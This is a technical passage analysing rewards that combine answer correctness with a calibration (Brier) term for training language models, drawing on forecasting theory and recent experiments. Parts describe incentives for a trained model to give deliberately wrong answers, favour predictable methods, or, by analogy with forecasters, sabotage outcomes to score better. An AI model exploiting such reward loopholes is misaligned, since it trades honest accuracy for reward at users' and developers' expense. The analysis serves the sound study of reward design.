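Damani and colleagues write that the calibration term "comes at no cost in accuracy", and later work repeats the point. For example, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the analysis of RLCR as showing that the term does not hurt accuracy.

The theorem behind the claim is correct, but it compares single answers, each with a fixed chance p of being right. It extends to whole policies if the model can choose its answer to each question freely, without affecting its other answers or the information it has when it states its confidence. The answer with the highest p on each question then also has the highest p², so choosing it every time maximizes both accuracy and reward.

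Under those conditions, a model that could give the better of A's and B's answers to each question would beat both policies on accuracy and expected reward. It would be 95% sure of half its answers and 60% sure of the rest, so its accuracy would be 0.775 and its expected reward about 0.631. Accuracy and reward conflict only if something prevents the model from choosing the better answer to each question.

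Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reach a similar conclusion about training on correctness alone. They show that several popular algorithms each maximise the average, over questions, of an increasing function h(t), where t is the model's chance of answering a question correctly. For the simplest algorithm, h(t) = t, so the average is the model's accuracy. For GRPO, h(t) is close to arcsin(√t), and for a method that keeps only correct samples it is close to log(t). If the model can learn to answer every question correctly, doing so maximises the average for every h, so the choice of h doesn't change the best policy. When training has to trade one question against another, the choice can matter, and Davis and Recht say that its practical effects are hard to guess.

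RLCR corresponds to h(t) = t², provided that the model can't tell which of its attempts at a question are right. This function rises fastest where t is high, so it favours progress on easy questions, unlike the logarithm, which rises fastest where t is low and favours progress on hard ones.

### When questions compete for the same capacity

Suppose a test is split equally between easy and hard questions, and a model has room for only one of two improvements. It could raise its chance of success on the easy questions from 0.90 to 0.95, or on the hard questions from 0.10 to 0.20. Its overall accuracy starts at 50%, and would rise to 52.5% with the first improvement or 55% with the second. But under RLCR, the first improvement adds 0.9025 − 0.81 = 0.0925 to the average reward for its group, while the second adds only 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, so RLCR favours the improvement that leaves the model less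 accurate.

For very small improvements, the reward rises at a rate of 2p, so an improvement at p = 0.9 raises it nine times as much as the same improvement at p = 0.1. A lower calibration weight reduces this difference. At k = 1/3, going from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the reward by 0.077, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 raises it by 0.064, so the larger gain in accuracy is rewarded more. Above a k of about 0.44, the smaller gain is rewarded more.

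There is good evidence that training on some questions can make a model worse at others. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained small models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. Average accuracy rose, but the updates increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to other problems. After about 300 steps, the trained model could solve fewer of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts than the untrained model could. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), retraining on one problem raised a model's successes on it from 11 to 16 out of 16, but its successes on a related family of problems fell from 64 to 23 out of 64.

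Training often favours easy problems even without a confidence term. In *POPE* (2026), adding an unrelated easy problem to training stalled progress on a hard one. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that training on correctness mainly improves accuracy on problems that are already easy, although models trained only on hard problems gradually get worse at easy ones. RLCR's extra reward for progress at high p would push training further towards easy problems.

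These four studies show that questions interfere with each other, but none used a joint reward, so they don't show whether a confidence term has made any model less accurate. Interference also doesn't prove that a model lacks the capacity to learn both things. *POPE* reports that giving the model guidance on the hard problem reduced the interference.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) changed how training scaled its rewards, and a model with 4 billion parameters learned to follow the accuracy targets users might set. It declined about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at a target of 0.9. Earlier researchers had argued that a single model has too little capacity to follow every such target, but the apparent limit may be a fault in the training method. The case for a conflict is strongest for individual updates. When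 an update helps one question and hurts another, RLCR always gives more weight to the one the model is already more likely to get right.

Tan and colleagues also expect a trade-off when capacity is limited, but they describe it as one between accuracy and calibration. Policies A and B are both perfectly calibrated, so the trade-off here is between accuracy and spread.

### When methods reveal different amounts about their own success

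The conflict can also arise on a single question. Xuan and colleagues point out that a code interpreter often fails visibly, for example with a syntax error or a crash, although a program that runs can still be wrong. A web search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. They suggest this difference helps explain why search tools made the models they studied overconfident.

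In this invented example, which uses the same probabilities as policies A and B, a model can make one tool call before it answers. If it searches, it has a 60% chance of being right and learns nothing about whether it succeeded. If it writes a program, half the time the program runs cleanly and the answer is 95% likely to be right. Otherwise the program crashes and the model has to guess, with a 15% chance of being right. The program therefore gives the model a lower overall chance of being right, 55%, but a higher expected reward, 0.4625 compared with 0.36 for the search.

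GRPO compares responses to the same question, so it would tend to make the model write programs more often. The RLCR theorem doesn't apply to this example because it takes the probability attached to each answer as given, while here the choice of method determines what information the model has when it states its confidence.

### Could the model use both methods?

An obvious objection is that the model should write the program first and search if it crashes. If the search is still right 60% of the time after a crash, this gives the accuracy of 0.775 and reward of 0.631 calculated earlier. Questions that make the program crash may also be harder to answer by searching. Suppose the search is right 90% of the time where the program runs and 30% where it crashes. Using both methods would still give higher accuracy (0.625) and reward (about 0.496) than either method alone.

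The objection is correct whenever the model can use both methods without limiting either. After seeing what the program did, it can choose whichever answer is more likely to be right, so its accuracy and reward are at least as high as with either method alone. A model with plenty of time, tool calls and capacity may therefore lose no accuracy. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment may have been close to this case. The trained model's responses averaged 249 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the training allowed 1,536, so it rarely had to choose between working on an answer and examining it.

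If the budget is limited, however, the conflict returns at the last step. Suppose a model has an answer that is 60% likely to be right and enough budget for one more action. More work on the answer would raise its chance to 65%, giving an average RLCR reward of 0.65² = 0.4225. A conclusive check would leave the answer unchanged but reveal whether it is right, so the model could state a confidence of 1 or 0 and receive an average reward of 0.60. If the model could switch after a failed check to a second guess with a 10% chance of being right, its average reward would rise to 0.604, but its accuracy would still be only 64%. RLVR therefore favours more work on the answer, while RLCR favours the check.

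### When accuracy and reward agree

Accuracy and reward agree if one policy is at least as likely as the other to be right on every question. They also agree if one policy's truthful confidences, sorted from highest to lowest, are at least as high as the other's in every position, even if the questions in those positions differ. That policy is at least as accurate and earns at least as much under any reward for which V never falls as confidence rises. The combined policy, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.60, passes this test against both A and B. Neither A nor B passes it against the other, because B's confidences are higher than A's in the top half of the sorted list and lower in the bottom half.

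The threshold quizzes in the previous section give a more exact condition. With the threshold at 0, a policy's average score is its accuracy. Every smooth, proper reward that never favours a worse answer combines such quizzes with fixed rewards for right and wrong answers. A policy that scores at least as well as another at every threshold therefore earns at least as much under all of these rewards. If it does worse at any threshold, a reward with enough weight near that threshold will rank it lower.

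A scores higher than B at thresholds below 0.25, and B scores higher between 0.25 and 0.95. RLCR puts about 56% of its weight on the thresholds where B scores higher, and B's lead there outweighs A's lead at thresholds below 0.25.

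## What does forecasting theory say about forecasters who can affect the outcome?

Early work on proper scoring rules assumed that forecasters can't affect the events they forecast. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). Economists and computer scientists have since dropped the assumption and found that someone paid for a good forecast of an event they can influence may make the event easier to predict instead of making it turn out well.

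When a forecast affects the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score can be inaccurate. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. The forecast with the best expected score is 70%. At that forecast the patient gets no extra care, so the forecast is 20 percentage points too low. Any higher forecast triggers the care and is therefore more than 50 points too high. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows more generally that strictly proper scoring rules can fail to deter this kind of manipulation, and *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) warns that experts may prefer to bring about less uncertain (lower-entropy) outcomes.

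A language model that rates its own answers affects the outcome through the answer it gives, not the confidence it states. The closest parallels are therefore forecasters who can act on the world or recommend what to do.

### Forecasters who can commit sabotage

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009), Shi, Conitzer and Guo begin with prediction markets, where people profit from correct forecasts. A market on terrorist attacks could reward someone for carrying one out, and a company's internal market on a product launch could reward sabotage. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to harm the principal, the person who pays for the forecasts. In their model, as Boutilier explains in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), experts can act to change the probabilities after reporting.

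When the principal wants a yes/no event to happen, the forecaster never gains from sabotage if, at every stated probability, they score at least as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. This means that V must never fall, which is the same condition as for deliberately wrong answers. Under the Brier penalty alone, an employee who gives the launch a 60% chance expects to score −0.24, but could score 0 by forecasting failure with certainty and then causing it.

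Shi and colleagues characterise all the proper scoring rules that are principal-aligned. They also prove that, with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism can cost the principal on the order of n times as much as one that isn't aligned (the "overpayment" result).

Suppose the principal runs a simple market that pays each forecaster for reducing the Brier penalty of the previous forecast. Someone who lowers the forecast for the launch from 0.8 to 0.6 gains 0.28 if the launch fails and loses 0.12 if it succeeds. To remove the incentive for sabotage, the principal has to add a bonus of at least 0.40 for success, and every forecaster who might lower the forecast needs such a bonus. Without the bonuses, the total payment equals the reduction in penalty from the first forecast to the last, however many people take part.

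This cost matters little for a language model, because its reward is only a number in a training program. In a joint reward, the credit for a correct answer already serves as the bonus.

### Paying for a recommendation and a forecast

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a setting even closer to a joint reward. A firm asks an expert which action to take and what will happen if it takes that action. The firm follows the recommendation, observes the outcome and pays the expert by a formula agreed in advance.

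Scoring only the forecast can lead an expert to recommend a bad action. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to lead to a bad one. Under the version of the Brier score that Oesterheld and Conitzer use, where higher is better, an honest forecast earns 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one.

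They call a payment rule proper if the expert gets the highest expected payment by recommending the best action and forecasting honestly. In their general setting, the firm may also see some private evidence before it acts, and the expert forecasts that evidence too. Let Q be the list of probabilities for each possible piece of evidence. Let µ be the list of each probability multiplied by the expected utility of following the recommendation once that evidence appears. Write x for these two lists as the expert believes them and x̂ for the same lists as the expert reports them. Setting some extreme cases aside, their Theorem 5.1 says that a rule is proper if and only if its expected payment has the form

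F(x̂) + F′(x̂) · (x − x̂),

for some convex function F with slope F′ (at a corner, F′ is the slope of a plane that touches F there from below). The parts of F′ that multiply µ must never be negative. Where those parts are positive, recommending the best action is strictly better than recommending a worse one.

For a question with no private evidence, let a right answer have utility 1 and a wrong one 0. Then µ is p, the expert's report is q, and F is V. The payment becomes

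V(q) + V′(q)(c − q),

where V is convex and never falls. These are the same conditions that Tan and colleagues give for joint rewards. With V(p) = p², the payment is 2qc − q², which is the RLCR reward. Oesterheld and Conitzer's simplest example reduces to half of this plus a constant, so they had essentially written down the RLCR reward several years before Damani and colleagues trained models on it.

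Their theory also covers cases with more than two outcomes, where a proper rule can strictly reward honesty only about the expected utility of the recommended action. For example, if a grader gave partial credit, a joint reward could train a model to state its expected mark honestly, but not its chance of full marks. The expected mark and the chance of full marks are the same when answers can only be right or wrong.

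Oesterheld and Conitzer explain proper rules as a sale of shares in the principal's project. Under RLCR, each share pays 1 if the answer is right, and a model that states q buys 2q shares for q² in total. Each further share costs more, so the model stops buying when the price of the next share reaches its chance of being right. At q = 0.7, it buys 1.4 shares for 0.49 and nets 0.91 if it is right and −0.49 if it is wrong. A reward for deliberate errors corresponds to short-selling, or betting against the project. At k = 2, a model that states 0.1 holds −0.6 shares.

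The same picture explains why a reward without short-selling can still favour a less accurate policy. RLVR gives the model one share per answer, so only the average chance of success matters, whereas RLCR lets the model decide how many shares to buy after learning something about its answer. This choice is like a financial option, which is worth more when the underlying asset's value varies more. Policy A, which is 60% sure of every answer, always buys 1.2 shares. Policy B buys 1.9 when it is 95% sure and only 0.3 when it is 15% sure.

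Oesterheld and Conitzer recognise a related problem with their strictly proper rules, which generally give experts a positive expected reward even when the experts' information has no value to the principal. The only solution they see is to pay experts according to how much the principal would be willing to pay for the information in advance.

### Adding a small score to the outcome

Boeken and colleagues study a forecaster who predicts what would follow from each possible action, after which a decision maker takes the action that looks best. Their Theorem 4 pays the forecaster

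utility of the outcome + Δ × proper score for the forecast of the chosen action.

The utility and the score both lie between 0 and 1. Δ must be smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions, so that a better score can't make up for a worse action. If the score is strictly proper, an honest forecast of the chosen action is also the only optimal one.

If utility is correctness and the score is 1 − (q − c)², this payment is correctness minus Δ times the Brier penalty, plus a constant, so Δ corresponds to the calibration weight k. For single answers, the limit on Δ is stricter than necessary, because a more likely answer already earns more at any k up to 1. The theorem also applies to whole policies if we treat each policy as an action. Policies A and B differ in accuracy by 0.05, so the theorem guarantees the right ranking for k below 0.05. The k/4 limit on lost accuracy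 extends the guarantee to any k below 0.2, and for this pair the ranking changes only at about 0.33.

Boeken and colleagues consider choices with a clear gap between the options, such as whether to perform a risky operation. In training, two policies can differ in accuracy by an arbitrarily small amount, so no positive k is small enough for every gap. Even to keep the more accurate policy ahead when the difference is 0.01 percentage points, k would have to be below 0.0004. A model whose truthful confidence is 0.7 would then lose less than 0.00004 in average reward by stating 1, which would be very hard to detect when individual rewards jump between 0 and 1.

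However, when the gap is smaller than k/4, choosing the less accurate policy lowers accuracy by less than k/4. A series of such choices can't lower accuracy by more than k/4 in total, provided each one raises the reward and the model is truthful at the start and the end.

Boeken and colleagues also propose a way to avoid rewarding predictability. They drop the p(1 − p) term from the Brier penalty and penalise the forecaster only for an estimate of (q − p)², the part that comes from misreporting. An honest forecast then receives zero penalty on average, however uncertain the outcome. The estimate requires at least two outcomes of the same action, so that the principal can compare the forecast with a frequency. A developer can sample many answers to one question, but those answers won't all have the same p if the model has good reason to trust some more than others.

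### Experts who steer the decision

Hudson uses an example from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 work on decision markets, as do Boeken and colleagues. One action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. If the expert reports both chances honestly, the decision maker takes the better action and the expert's average Brier penalty is 0.25. If the expert claims the better action has only a 20% chance but is honest about the other, the decision maker takes the worse action and the expert's average penalty falls to 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie because the better action is never tried. As *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explains, ordinary proper scoring breaks down when the report determines which outcome people observe.

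Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, one that treats good and bad outcomes alike, solves this problem if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. RLCR isn't symmetric, because it rewards correct answers. Its reward would be 0.25 for the better action and about 0.06 for the worse one.

Hudson's solution keeps the symmetry but adds a second expert with the same information. Each expert receives their own score minus the other's. When both are honest, their scores cancel whichever action the decision maker takes, so neither gains by steering the decision maker towards a predictable action. Hudson proves that the decision maker can then find the best action and get an honest forecast of it, and that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum rules like this work for all preferences.

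In Hudson's experiments, small models forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, and a simulated decision maker used the forecasts to choose an action. With ordinary scoring, the models became most accurate about the actions the decision maker chose, but their forecasts across all actions improved at first and then got sharply worse. The decision maker's utility levelled off earlier and at a lower level than with zero-sum scoring. Hudson deliberately let the training algorithm account for the effect of forecasts on decisions, so the experiment is stronger evidence that zero-sum scoring works than that models would learn to steer decisions on their own.

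Zero-sum scoring would remove the advantage policy B gets from its wider spread if the second forecaster saw the same program output. Both would state the same confidence, either 0.95 or 0.15, and their scores would cancel. If the second forecaster saw only the question and always stated 0.55, policy B would still earn an extra 0.16 on average because its confidence would reflect the program output.

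In an online discussion of an early version of Hudson's work, one commenter suggested a simpler method that uses two predictors. The first recommends an action and is rewarded in proportion to how good the outcome is. The second forecasts the outcome of that action and is scored with a proper scoring rule. In the example with tools, the first would choose the web search, which is right 60% of the time, and the second would state a confidence of 0.6. This works even if the two predictors have different information. Hudson's approach has the advantage that nobody needs to put a number on how good each outcome is, but for questions with an answer key, correctness already provides that number.

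### Why economists want V to bend

Under the commenter's proposal, neither predictor has a reason to prefer a method that reveals whether it has worked. A large literature on scoring rules treats this as a failure, because its aim is to get experts to find things out. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*, give the example of a reviewer who could judge a paper by its length and grammar or actually read it. The reviewer's expected gain from learning more is

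average of V(updated probability) − V(original probability).

This gain is zero if V is a straight line, and grows as V becomes more curved. An expert who starts at 0.6 and expects research to be equally likely to move the probability to 0.9 or 0.3 gains 0.09 on average under the Brier score, so the expert will do the research only if it costs less than that. The same convexity that lets a less accurate policy score higher also gives the expert a reason to do the research.

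When the principal knows the expert's starting probability and payments must lie between 0 and 1, a V-shaped curve with its corner at that probability gives the strongest incentive. If the starting probability is 0.6, an expert who forecasts above 0.6 would receive about 0.83 for success and 0 for failure, while one who forecasts below 0.6 would receive about 0.17 for success and 1 for failure. The gain from research rises to 0.25. But an expert who can cause failure would now earn 1 by doing so, more than the 0.83 for guaranteeing success.

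A bonus of 0.83 for success removes that incentive without changing the gain from research, because adding a straight line to V leaves its bend unchanged. Apart from scale and a constant, the resulting rule is the threshold quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues, with the threshold at 0.6. A single bend is less suitable when starting probabilities vary, as they do across a model's questions. In Chen and Yu's simulations with unknown starting probabilities, the V-shaped rule performed worst.

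Curvature also limits how far other incentives can distort a report. Boutilier describes a mayor who asks a weather forecaster with ties to an indoor venue whether to hold a ceremony outdoors. If the mayor knows how much the forecaster would gain from the indoor venue, a compensating payment can restore honesty. If not, Boutilier shows that how far the forecaster might misreport depends on how strongly the total payment curves. For a language model, suppose another part of training adds 0.05q to the reward because people like confident answers. With the Brier penalty, the best report becomes p + 0.025/k, up to a maximum of 1. The report is then too high by 0.025 at k = 1, but by 0.25 at k = 0.1. A developer who lowers k to protect accuracy therefore makes the stated confidence easier to distort.

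### How far the analogy extends to a trained model

The formulas apply exactly, because any proper joint reward based on one answer, one confidence and one right-or-wrong outcome has a curve V. They hold even if the model does not scheme. Hudson lists several ways a trained forecaster might come to exploit its influence even if its training ignores that influence, such as learning to search for high-scoring predictions. None of these is necessary under a joint reward, because it directly reinforces whichever answers and confidences score well.

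The work on information acquisition applies less directly. Chen and Yu's expert learns about a fixed event, so the updated probabilities average out to the original one, and a principal who pays for the research never has to trade accuracy for information. A model that writes a program instead of searching changes its answer as well as its information about that answer, and its average chance of being right falls from 0.60 to 0.55. Under RLCR, the extra information adds 0.16 to its expected reward and the lower accuracy subtracts 0.0575.

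Risk aversion can also lead a forecaster to misreport their belief. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) considers an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success. Under a version of the Brier score with a maximum of 100, the honest forecast scores 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A forecast of 50% scores 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will choose it. Risk aversion matters less for a model whose training maximises its average reward.

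The theorems about experts also take an expert's beliefs as given and apply to one decision at a time. Like the RLCR theorem, they therefore don't guarantee that the reward ranks whole policies by accuracy.

A principal in a decision market sees only the outcome of the action taken, but a developer with an answer key can sample several answers to the same question and check them all. The impossibility results that depend on unseen outcomes therefore don't prevent a developer from comparing the answer a model gave with others it could have given.

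## Could lost accuracy come from the training process instead of the reward?

Training starts from one model and makes many small changes, each based on responses the model wrote, so it can miss the policy with the highest reward. If a model trained with a joint reward ends up less accurate than one trained with RLVR, the joint reward may be higher for the less accurate policy, just as RLCR gives policy B a higher reward than policy A. It is also possible that a more accurate policy would have received a higher reward, but training never reached it.

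Two experiments with the same reward suggest that the training process matters. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. Its accuracy averaged 56.5% on five tests, compared with 60.4% when the model was trained on correctness alone. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, used the same model, reward and problem collection. On their eight mathematics tests, accuracy was 65.3% with RLCR and 64.2% with correctness alone. The two experiments used different tests and training settings, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a preference built into the reward can't by itself explain why accuracy fell in only one of them.

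### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Ma and colleagues use a theorem about gradients to explain the accuracy loss they observed. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to a model raises some quantity fastest. In Proposition 4.2, they state that, for an overconfident model, the gradient that raises accuracy conflicts with the gradient that improves calibration.

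The theorem concerns a single question. Each response the model might write is right (R = 1) or wrong (R = 0) and has a confidence φ between 0 and 1. The model's accuracy on the question is the average of R over its responses, and its confidence is the average of φ. The calibration loss grows with the gap between the two. The theorem assumes that the model's confidence is higher than its accuracy, and that R and φ have a positive covariance, so right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

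Raising accuracy means making right responses more likely. Lowering average confidence means making high-confidence responses less likely, and those are more often the right ones. The inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict, is

−(slope of the loss as confidence rises) × (covariance of R and φ).

(The last step of the proof is exact only if the model can change the probability of every response separately.)

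Suppose half of the responses are right, with a confidence of 0.9, and half are wrong, with a confidence of 0.7. Accuracy is 0.5, average confidence is 0.8 and the covariance between correctness and confidence is 0.05. If the loss is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, its slope is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the inner product is −0.6 × 0.05 = −0.03.

The slope is zero once average confidence equals accuracy, so the conflict disappears when the model is truthful. Policies A and B are both truthful, so this calibration loss is zero for each, and the theorem doesn't explain the preference for B. The theorem describes a possible obstacle to becoming calibrated. The preference for B comes from the convexity of V, which remains when both models are truthful.

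Even as an account of the path to calibration, the theorem is incomplete, because its proof treats the accuracy in the calibration loss as fixed, although accuracy changes as the model changes. In the example, if the share of right responses rises from 50% to 60%, average confidence rises only from 0.80 to 0.82, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22. Including the change in accuracy moves the inner product from −0.03 to +0.12. If the calibration loss is the square of this gap, the corrected product can't be negative for an overconfident model, because replacing wrong responses with right ones never raises average confidence by more than it raises accuracy.

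RLCR applies the Brier penalty to each response instead of using this loss. A right response with confidence 0.9 loses 0.01, and a wrong one with confidence 0.7 loses 0.49, so for this overconfident model the confidence term strengthens the incentive to answer correctly. A model can also improve its calibration without losing accuracy, by keeping its answers and stating lower confidence. The proposition is therefore a weak explanation for RLCR's loss of accuracy in this experiment.

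### When a right answer is outnumbered

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case of training moving in the wrong direction. The method samples several answers to a question and treats agreement among them as confidence, so the model doesn't state one. During training, the reward for a right answer is the share of the other answers that agree with it, and the reward for a wrong answer is the share that disagree with it.

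Suppose a model gives eight answers, one right and seven wrong in different ways. The right answer agrees with none of the others and gets a reward of 0, while each wrong answer gets 1. The right answer is below the group average of 0.875, so GRPO makes it less likely. If a right answer also gets 1 for correctness and the agreement term has weight k, the right answer gets 1 and each wrong one gets k, so the right answer ranks first only if k is below 1.

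The same problem can affect questions the model answers correctly more often. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, all right answers are the same, and no two wrong answers match. The average reward is 1 + kp for a right answer and k for a wrong one, so training favours right answers only when p is above 1 − 1/k. This is the same threshold as for deliberately wrong answers under k times the Brier penalty.

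At k = 1.2 the threshold is one in six, so training would push a model that starts with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly towards always being wrong. Always being wrong would earn 1.2, far less than the 2.2 for always being right, so the lost accuracy would come from the training process. If the model could never do better than 10% on that question, the loss would come from the reward itself, because always being wrong would earn more than anything else the model could do.

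Yu and colleagues therefore raise the weight gradually. It starts at 0.8, where a right answer always earns more than a wrong one, and follows an S-shaped curve to 1.2, passing 1 halfway through training. They expect right answers to be common by the time the weight is high enough to work against isolated ones.

On HotpotQA without the supporting paragraphs, rewarding the agreement term alone cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 training examples. Rewarding correctness alone raised accuracy to 31%, and the combined reward with the rising weight raised it to 27%. Since 73% of answers were wrong at the end of the combined run, many questions may have been below the threshold when the weight passed 1.

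In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, the rising S-shaped weight gave a final calibration error of 0.115, compared with 0.118 for a constant weight of 1 and 0.125 for a weight that rose in a straight line. The schedule made little difference to calibration, and the comparison didn't measure whether the gradual increase protects accuracy.

### Training learns only from the confidences a model states

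Reinforcement learning only rewards responses that the model has written, so a model that never states a confidence of 0.3 can't learn that 0.3 would have received a higher reward. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models before any reinforcement learning. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was high even for wrong answers.

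Their Proposition 1 gives the strength of the push towards each possible confidence value:

(probability of stating it) × (its average reward − the average reward over all stated values).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.9 98% of the time and 0.3 the other 2%. Under the Brier penalty, 0.3 scores −0.21 on average and 0.9 scores −0.57, but the push towards 0.3 is only about 0.007. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.09, about 13 times as strong. At the 2% rate, 85% of groups of eight samples would contain no 0.3.

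When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell, but its AUROC didn't improve, meaning that its confidence didn't get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The confidence it stated mostly moved between a few high values. This may weaken the reward's preference for policies like B in practice, because a model that rarely states low confidence can't earn the extra reward for identifying its wrong answers.

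They then added a fine-tuning stage that taught the model to use the whole range of confidences before the same RLCR training. Accuracy on the mathematics tests rose from 65.3% to 67.2%, and the average Brier penalty fell from 0.144 to 0.128. The joint reward, accuracy minus the penalty, therefore rose from 0.509 to 0.544. The first run had missed a policy that was better on both measures, so the reward didn't favour the first run's lower accuracy. Fine-tuning alone had slightly lowered accuracy, from 59.3% to 58.5%, so the gain also required the reinforcement learning that followed.

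### A formatting habit that looked like forgetting

Damani and colleagues report a much larger loss. They fine-tuned a mathematics model on written analyses of uncertainty before applying RLCR. The resulting model was 43.8% accurate on five unfamiliar datasets, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model, 50.9% for plain RLCR and 52.5% for RLVR.

They first suspected that fine-tuning had made the model forget things it had known. When they read its responses, they found that it often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. They then told the model in the prompt not to put arbitrary numbers there when a question wasn't about mathematics. Accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets rose to 49.8%, which closed about 85% of the gap with plain RLCR.

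The joint reward didn't favour the bad habit. Accuracy minus the average Brier penalty rose from 0.198 before the change to 0.248 after it, while the penalty itself went from 0.24 to 0.25. Training used only mathematics problems, so the reward also hadn't directly selected the model's behaviour on these datasets. Someone who saw only the drop to 43.8% could easily have blamed the confidence term, although a formatting error caused most of the drop.

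### Measurements that would separate the causes

A fair comparison needs the same prompt for both models, because asking for a confidence can itself lower accuracy. When Ma and colleagues asked their correctness-trained model to state a confidence, its accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.4%, which removed most of its lead over RLCR's 56.5%. That model had not been trained on the format, so the comparison may understate the accuracy it could reach with training. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its accuracy from 63.0% to 62.3%, close to RLCR's 62.1%.

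The next step is to compare joint rewards, but the more accurate model first needs well-judged confidences, or it may score badly just because it is overconfident. Damani and colleagues made this comparison possible by training a separate classifier to estimate the chance that each RLVR answer was right.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Brier penalty | Accuracy minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLVR, own confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.26 |
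| HotpotQA | RLVR, classifier's confidence | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics | RLVR, own confidence | 72.9% | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | RLVR, classifier's confidence | 72.9% | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.17 | 0.56 |

If the more accurate model still gets less reward after this correction, the reward favours the less accurate one. If it gets more, training failed to reach a better policy. On mathematics, the RLVR answers with the classifier's confidences get more reward than RLCR, so the reward does not justify even RLCR's tiny loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, the two are tied. However, the classifier is a second full-sized model, and the trained model might not be able to judge its own answers as well.

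Another test is to start from an accurate model with truthful confidence and continue training it on the joint reward. If accuracy falls while the average joint reward rises, the reward caused the drop. The earlier experiment that trained an accurate model on the Brier penalty alone is an extreme example, since the model's accuracy fell to zero as its reward reached the maximum.

Damani and colleagues produced a similar failure with the log score, this time from an untrained starting point. A model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and had to predict the next one. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time. With the log score, it gave an invalid answer with confidence 0 on nearly every question. The reward explains this collapse, because under the log score an invalid answer earns more than an attempt with a one-third chance of success, even if the attempt's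 confidence is truthful. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the log score didn't collapse, but its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier penalty. That smaller loss could come from either the reward or the training process.

It would also help to record accuracy separately for easy and hard questions. Because RLCR favours progress on easy questions, a loss caused by the reward should occur mainly on hard ones. There is no particular reason to expect that pattern if the loss comes from a formatting error or a bad prompt.

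The results from Ma and colleagues partly fit it. When the correctness-trained model had to state a confidence, RLCR was more accurate than that model on the three easier tests and less accurate on the two hardest, which come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). On the 2024 AIME problems, RLCR scored 32.8% and the correctness-trained model scored 40.0%. But that test has only 30 problems, each attempted four times, so the difference is about nine answers out of 120. Repeated training runs at several calibration weights, including zero, with the same prompt throughout, would show whether the losses on hard questions are real and whether they grow with k.

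## Can the reward be redesigned to protect accuracy?

Developers can keep a joint reward as a single number but give the confidence term less weight, limit the confidences a model can state, widen the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, or change the shape of the scoring rule. The basic joint reward is still in use. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, adds a Brier term to the correctness reward and aims to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy".

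The lowest slope of V shows whether a change to the reward removes the incentive for deliberate errors. If the slope is never negative, deliberate errors never increase the expected reward. The reward for a wide spread of confidence needs a different measure, which is how much less accurate one truthful policy can be than another and still outrank it. If V(0) = 0 and V(1) = 1, the maximum is the largest gap between p and V(p). As before, the extreme case compares a policy that always knows whether it is right with one that is equally sure of every answer.

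### Lowering the calibration weight

Under the Brier penalty, the lowest slope of V is 1 − k, so any k up to 1 removes the incentive for deliberate errors. Lowering k reduces the largest accuracy loss, k/4, but weakens the incentive for honesty in the same proportion, because a model that states confidence q when its true chance of being correct is p loses k(q − p)² on average.

| | k = 1 | k = 1/3 | k = 0.1 |
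|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest slope of V | 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Largest accuracy loss (percentage points) | 25 | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| Reward of policy A (60% accurate) | 0.360 | 0.520 | 0.576 |
| Reward of policy B (55% accurate) | 0.463 | 0.521 | 0.541 |
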